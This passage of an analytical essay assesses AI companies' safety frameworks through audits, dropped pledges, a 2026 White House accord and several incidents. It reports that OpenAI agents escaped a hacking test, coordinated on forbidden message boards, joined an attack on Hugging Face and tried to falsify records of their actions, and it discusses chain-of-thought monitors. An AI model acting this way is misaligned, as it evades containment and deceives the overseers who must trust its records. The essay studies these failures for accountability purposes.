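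Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

Anthropic's record on its own promises gives this criticism some support. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced the pledge with published goals that it would grade itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His reasoning may be sound, since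 a lone pause might achieve little, but the pledge mattered because competition gives Anthropic a reason not to pause.

In his November essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. TheZvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. The decision would rest with people who have worked for years, and raised $81 billion from the public, on the belief that Anthropic can build AI safely.

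## Audits of companies' written safety practices

A promise to stop building AI once it becomes too dangerous is worth more if the company has written down in advance what counts as too dangerous and who will decide. Auditors can check a company's published policy without its help. They list the practices of well-run dangerous industries, such as appointing a risk officer, and score how fully the company commits to each one in its policy. They then weight the scores by importance and add them up.

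### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took the criteria from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Three people worked on both papers, so the audit partly measures whether companies follow SaferAI's own advice.

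The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it is near the limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Marks run from 0% for a subject the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A decent answer with important gaps gets 50%. "We will" earns more than "we may consider" because nobody can hold a company to "we may consider". One researcher marked the first three parts, another marked governance, and two more checked everything for consistency. The 780 marks still depend on judgement, but the researchers published a reason for each, so a company that disagrees with a mark can challenge the reasoning.

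Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Six other companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit, including the French firm Mistral, had not published one, so they received no score.

Two of the top three scores warrant some caution. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which it has since replaced.

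### How xAI earned its mark for culture

Culture, one of six topics under governance, has three parts. xAI scored 50% for tone at the top, 50% for risk culture (building awareness of risk into daily work), and 75% for speak-up culture. If the three count equally, its culture score is about 58%.

That is a high mark in an audit where the median company scored 18% overall, and xAI did not have to do much to get it. For tone, the researchers credited xAI's statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", along with some warnings about misuse and loss of control. For risk culture, they credited a statement that the company may survey employees about future developments in AI, which seems generous given their own rule about the word "may". The mark for speaking up has firmer support, because xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about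 an imminent threat to the public.

Google DeepMind scored only 10% for tone, although its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The auditors read each company's safety framework but not interviews, so the tone scores cover only that document.

The rest of xAI's framework lowered its overall score. xAI scored 0% for protecting its models from theft because it wrote only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", without naming any. It scored 22%, 21%, 5% and 16% on the four parts of the audit, which average to its overall score of 16%.

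### What most frameworks lack

The audit's most useful number may be what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. This is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company achieved on each criterion.

| Part of the audit | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
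| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing any new practices. But some of the best marks went to companies that don't build the most capable models, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is easier for a company to publish an ambitious promise when it is unlikely to have to keep it.

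Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored 10% or less. Most frameworks list two to four kinds of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and give no method for adding to the list.

Every company also scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the gap that Campos and colleagues had noticed in early 2025. A complete risk tolerance states both a level of harm and the probability of it that the company would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI has a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but neither gives an acceptable probability.

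Of the safeguards, those against losing control of an AI system scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Anthropic committed to developing "an affirmative case" that its most advanced models are safe but gave no plan for doing so.

No company scored above 50% for committing to halt development if its safeguards fall short. Some companies also judge danger relative to what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model no longer qualifies once a rival releases one that could do the same thing. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without them, but required it to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Such a clause makes sense for one company in a race, but if every company has one,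 a single careless competitor can lower the standard for all of them.

Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. All twelve scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### A second audit with a wider view

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. An independent panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each area has four to ten indicators. The panel used American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

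eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The best grade for existential safety, or preparation for the most extreme dangers, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

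Five companies appear in both audits.

| Company | SaferAI score | Place among these five | Place in the Index (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 7 |

The companies rank in the same order except that Meta and Google DeepMind switch places, and they are only one percentage point apart in SaferAI's audit. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta wrote more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind does better when auditors also count published research and reports on individual models.

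This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both audits draw on some of the same documents and the people who run them share a worry about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute is also hardly neutral, since it campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, although it leaves the grading to its panel. Still, the audits are fairly good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than xAI has.

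The audits rate the best safety frameworks differently. The top grade for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's Index was a B-, while SaferAI gave its top framework about a third of the available marks. SaferAI compares companies with what it thinks a nuclear operator would have to do, a benchmark it calls aspirational. Neither result establishes whether a company is safe enough, and eWeek notes that the Index does not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

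### Promises weakened or dropped

xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while SaferAI was marking them. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement. The draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those for cyberattack skills, and the final version left the thresholds out.

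Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer. One threshold previously covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and now allows the company to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model.

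Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules, or may have learned that an early threshold was in the wrong place. But neither company published a justification for its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that a company can revise its policy openly. Anthropic now keeps a public log of changes to the goals that replaced the promise. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the first phase of some ambitious research projects was due, it moved the date to 30 September to work on another goal. It also decided not to set a new goal for data retention after completing an analysis under the old one, because it thought its internal processes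 would supply enough pressure. The log is a real gain in candour, but it also shows that deadlines do little to bind a company that can move them.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The only two companies that scored above 30% in SaferAI's audit are among the four that have since cut back their commitments.

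California's SB 53 may be making safety frameworks vaguer, because it lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that writes "we may test models as appropriate" can hardly break that commitment, so it risks less than one that writes "we will test every model." Unless a regulator also sets a minimum, such a law gives even careful companies a reason to write vague commitments.

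### Objections from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers confuse safety with alignment to human values. She says an assessor has to define how and where people will use a system before listing its hazards. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds and weather they designed the car for. The British definition of a safety case includes the same requirement. The AI companies, however, sell general-purpose models for nearly any application, and their frameworks mostly cover what a model can do.

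In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism". They think society should decide democratically how much risk to human life is acceptable, as it did for nuclear power. In their view, technologists have taken over that decision by appealing to an arms race and speculative existential dangers.

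Khlaaf is right that a capability test is not a safety case, but it can still be worth doing. Chemists measure how poisonous a substance is before they know who will buy it, and a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous in most settings. Her point about who decides how much risk is acceptable is harder to answer. SaferAI found that almost no company had sought outside guidance on its risk tolerance, let alone guidance from the public.

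Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can build superintelligence safely now. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare AI companies with American air traffic control, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year. When an engine fan blade broke, investigators knew it had been through 32,636 flight cycles and compared it with other cracked blades of the same type. Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing comparable in AI. They say companies do not understand what goes on inside their models and carry on despite warning signs.

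They also compare the odds that people in other fields have been willing to accept. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a crewed launch will kill its crew, who are volunteers. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. Amodei's lowest estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10%, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is loose because Amodei's figure includes many outcomes besides everyone dying, but no plausible adjustment would bring the two numbers close together.

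The comparison with aviation is unfair in one way, since aviation became this safe by investigating decades of crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this difference supports their argument, because humanity would not survive the first superintelligence disaster to investigate it. But their claim that no developer is even mildly cautious goes too far, since Anthropic screens its AI agents' actions before they take them.

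Their example also suggests, though they don't say so, that an AI company can't supply independent investigation by itself, however serious it is. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent government agency, investigates air accidents and writes the long reports they admire. Airlines and engine makers don't write the official reports on their own crashes.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, building superintelligence with today's methods would be unacceptable even for a company with a perfect score in SaferAI's audit. An audit of risk management rests on the assumption that the company can manage the risk.

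### Is the science too young for fixed standards?

Companies respond to such criticism by saying nobody knows enough yet to set firm rules. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Cohere leaves out self-replicating AI because it considers research on the danger too immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company if its competitors ignore them.

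This point has some merit. Engineers can calculate how often a fan blade will crack because they have broken many of them. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control, and a made-up number could be worse than none if it encouraged false confidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field, and that flexible policies suit a company that is still learning.

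But their own results show that gaps in the science don't excuse all the low scores. Even the combined best practice of all twelve companies scores only 39% on analysing risk, so there may be no good method for anyone to adopt. On governance, the combined best practice scores 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees for decades. AI companies could appoint these too, and promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, without any scientific advance.

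### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised some of the missing governance in a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about AI that outperforms all people.

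Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
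4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This is a considerable step compared with what SaferAI's audit found. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had scored 0% for internal audit, and of the six signatories only OpenAI had scored above 25% for a board committee on risk. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but these were to cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is easier and less useful than assessing whether the controls work.

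The accord does not address the gaps in risk analysis. None of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, and none requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no common testing method. Earlier that month, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, had complained that the companies were writing their own auditing standards, Hindustan Times reported.

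Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text says, though, that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

The signatories also agreed to meet and establish shared standards. In November, OpenAI made an early contribution by publishing internal figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they have not seen before. Altman linked the disclosure to the accord, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI gave up an advantage by publishing, because competitors can now see where it stands. But perplexity measures a model's capability before its later training, and it would help with safety only if the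 companies agreed on what to do when a model reaches a given level.

### Six percent of the computing power

Spending on safety is harder to fake than a written policy, and Anthropic has published a figure that approximates it. About 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety, which includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

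Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share devoted to safety was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls both figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Measuring computing power may also understate the safety effort, since training a large model uses a great deal of it and writing a good test can use very little.

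Nobody knows what the right share would be. Anthropic's figure covers one week, which the company chose, and no other frontier company has published a directly comparable figure. The closest is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that researchers' documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Because OpenAI reports a trend in people's time and Anthropic reports a share of machines' time, a reader can't tell which company does more of this work.

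The 6% figure will become more informative if Anthropic keeps publishing it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers and would expect them to change if the industry agreed to slow down. If the share stays the same after such an agreement, that will be evidence about the company's priorities that a framework could not provide.

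### Whether anyone follows the policy

An audit of a company's documents cannot show whether the company does what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked only whether commitments exist, not their quality. A company can score well by setting a threshold so high that no model will ever reach it, or by hiring an auditor who doesn't understand the subject. Excellent safety habits won't keep a company with a short policy from scoring badly.

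xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model. Anthropic shared the highest mark for safeguards against misuse, yet it disclosed in August 2026 that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody could have learned that from reading its policy.

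Outside assessors can find more problems when they examine a company's reasoning. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. SaferAI's method, by contrast, gives a company marks for publishing a risk assessment whether or not the argument in it works.

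Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's investigators worked inside the company with access to its internal data and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra then wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was her reading of METR's report and the policy, not a formal finding by METR. Other outsiders will find it hard to check because the published report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

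## Incidents and dismissals as tests of safety norms

The test of a written policy is whether a company follows it when doing so would lose money, cause delays or damage its reputation. Reports on individual cases describe these situations in more detail than audits do. A well-documented case can show that a norm failed or held once, but not how often either happens, because reporters cover failures more than quiet successes and AI companies usually hold most of the records of their own accidents.

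### How a warning got lost at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates one warning sign to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a forbidden message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

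The people who decided to go ahead had not heard what others in the organisation had noticed, as was also the case before the Challenger launch. NASA did have a formal launch constraint, which it waived. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a test or approve restarting it.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed something wrong three days later, when an alert went off on its own network. Agents had meanwhile taken control of a research cluster there. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert, but Hugging Face had already found the attack and made it public.

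Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed its role well within the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice. Finding out took longer, and a reporting deadline does little to shorten that delay if it starts only when the company knows.

Three days after the announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and Greg Brockman had declined to answer journalists' questions while the investigation continued, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack. A full technical report followed on 26 August.

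In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not told members of Congress whether it had identified every unauthorised action its models took, or how it could be sure.

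### Six days on the premises

OpenAI did invite independent review. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, which sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises, but after the team reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

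The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. OpenAI chose the dates under review and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted.

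METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack fell outside their task but took part anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR also corrected OpenAI's first account on at least one point. The company had said in July that the models were after the test's answers, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

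Two of METR's admitted limitations bear on its independence. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

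Airlines can't refuse an air accident investigation. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked for the same level of access that the US air accident board gets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that, by METR's standard, a full investigation would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months.

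Blumenthal cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given the investigators access to only one week of data. METR's account largely supports this, since virtually all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later, but METR also calls OpenAI "very forthcoming" with the extra data it asked for. The terms restricted the investigators' questions more tightly than their data, excluding whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

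A pattern of such incidents seems likely. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise forbidden message boards since at least May. Blumenthal's letter quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company. Neither account includes the number of incidents, and the investigators had no mandate to determine it.

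### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company also extended its use of monitoring software that it had not applied to the July tests. The software reads an agent's chain of thought, the notes in which a model works through a problem, and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

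Under the best of the new rules, staff should pause an activity when the most severe kind of alert goes off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch. Outsiders cannot yet see whether staff follow the rule.

### The three dismissals

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models keep writing out their reasoning in a form that people can follow. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni co-led an influential 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this readable reasoning, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. By summer 2026 all three were working on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation, Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, and Wang was a programme manager.

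The fullest account of how they lost their jobs is a *Wall Street Journal* report republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Together with the public statements of both sides, it gives this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Wang and other AI company employees sign an open letter on slowing AI development |
| August | Balesni and colleagues propose that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see; he discusses it with a board member and a senior executive |
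| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports on the Hugging Face incident |
| 1 September | The news site The Information reports that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model makes its reasoning harder to see |
| September | OpenAI opens a leak inquiry; security staff ask the three to unlock their personal phones |
| Week of 28 September | OpenAI calls the three to simultaneous meetings and fires them |
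| 1 October | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the dismissals |
| 7 October | A research leader tells staff that OpenAI "strongly" agrees with the recommendations in a letter from the three |
| 8 October | The three publish the letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in public |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The security staff suspected Greenblatt was the source of the leak, which he denies, and asked to see the researchers' Signal messages with him. Balesni says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

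Each reports hearing a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked the company to revoke that access. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

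The researchers believe these were pretexts. In his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he thinks the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. He also wrote that OpenAI gave him no other reason, but he and Balesni told the *Journal* that OpenAI's leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages. The two statements can be reconciled, because Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, who was working for METR, though the second makes OpenAI's complaint sound more specific.

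OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which the company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI maintains that each of them broke its rules more than once.

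Some evidence favors OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects earlier posts in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so, and Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. OpenAI evidently tolerated much public criticism from both men. But a company may tolerate gloomy forecasts more easily than a campaign against a design it uses, or close contact between its staff and outside investigators.

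OpenAI has not identified the information, the policy or the recipient. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable, but it has publicly accused three people of misconduct without giving them anything specific to answer. The researchers have not produced evidence of OpenAI's motive. They infer it from the timing, which also fits an ordinary search for the source of a leak. Some of the Signal messages that might settle the matter may no longer exist. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

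### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

The three say former colleagues have told them they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next. OpenAI replies that its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and that it encourages them to. Neither side has offered a survey or a named employee to support its claim. Zvi observes that people still at OpenAI have not commented, but they might be keeping quiet out of fear or ordinary discretion.

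The duty to report in the NSPE's code begins with the employer, and by their own account the researchers met that part of it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The duty doesn't entitle an engineer to give a design secret to a nonprofit whenever it seems useful, so if OpenAI could show that the researchers did this, it would have a respectable case for firing them.

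Speak-up culture is a harder test to pass because it depends on what the remaining staff believe. A company can fire someone for a good reason and still discourage everyone else from speaking up. OpenAI had a guard walk METR's main contact out of the building about five weeks after METR's report appeared, and by his account it gave him nothing in writing. Other employees can't tell which of his actions to avoid, so the safest choice is to avoid METR. Retaliation remains unproven, but even if OpenAI's account is true, the way it handled the dismissals probably damaged its speak-up culture.

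The letter proposed a simple remedy, asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also urged the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, and so far OpenAI hasn't. In October it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

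Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack first and outside researchers found the German website. But neither could have described what the agents were thinking, which only OpenAI's logs could show. On 31 October, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists.

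### The law that protected them, or didn't

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as the recipients of protected reports.

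Employers must also provide a way for these employees to report concerns anonymously, update them every month on any investigation, and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) adds that employers must remind staff of their rights in writing every year. The law clearly applies to OpenAI, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named in January 2026 as the only publicly known "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties.

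SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR, Redwood or the press. The law protects an employee who warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it may not protect one who gives the same warning to an outside assessor, even if the employer invited the assessor in. The researchers' conversations with executives and a board member come closer to what the law covers. To be protected, the researchers would still have to show that they had reported a catastrophic risk or a violation, not just argued for a different research policy, and that OpenAI fired them for reporting it.

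The gap matters more now that companies are letting outside evaluators into their offices. SB 53 became law a year before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this, so legislators understandably did not have such evaluators in mind.

### Two earlier cases

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported his complaint that the team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI closed the team that week and spread its work across other groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before, said he gave up his shares so that he would remain free to criticise the company.

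Leike's complaint was more useful than most because it cited a promise with a specific figure. OpenAI says it has put significantly more computing power into monitoring since the Hugging Face incident, but it has not published a share to compare with the promised 20%.

In the other case, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the company for breaking with the practice of other leading developers. Both worked for rivals, so they had an interest in embarrassing xAI, but anyone could check the facts. xAI published a report on the model the following month, too late to inform the decision to release it. The episode shows that an informal norm existed and that researchers at other companies were willing to defend it, although they could not enforce it.

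California has since turned part of that norm into law. SB 53 requires large AI companies to report publicly on their safety protocols and the potential risks of their technology (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). At the start of 2026, however, LawAI placed xAI in the less strictly regulated of the law's two categories.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

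On 28 September 2026, the same week it fired the three researchers, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users truthfully what it had done, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference.

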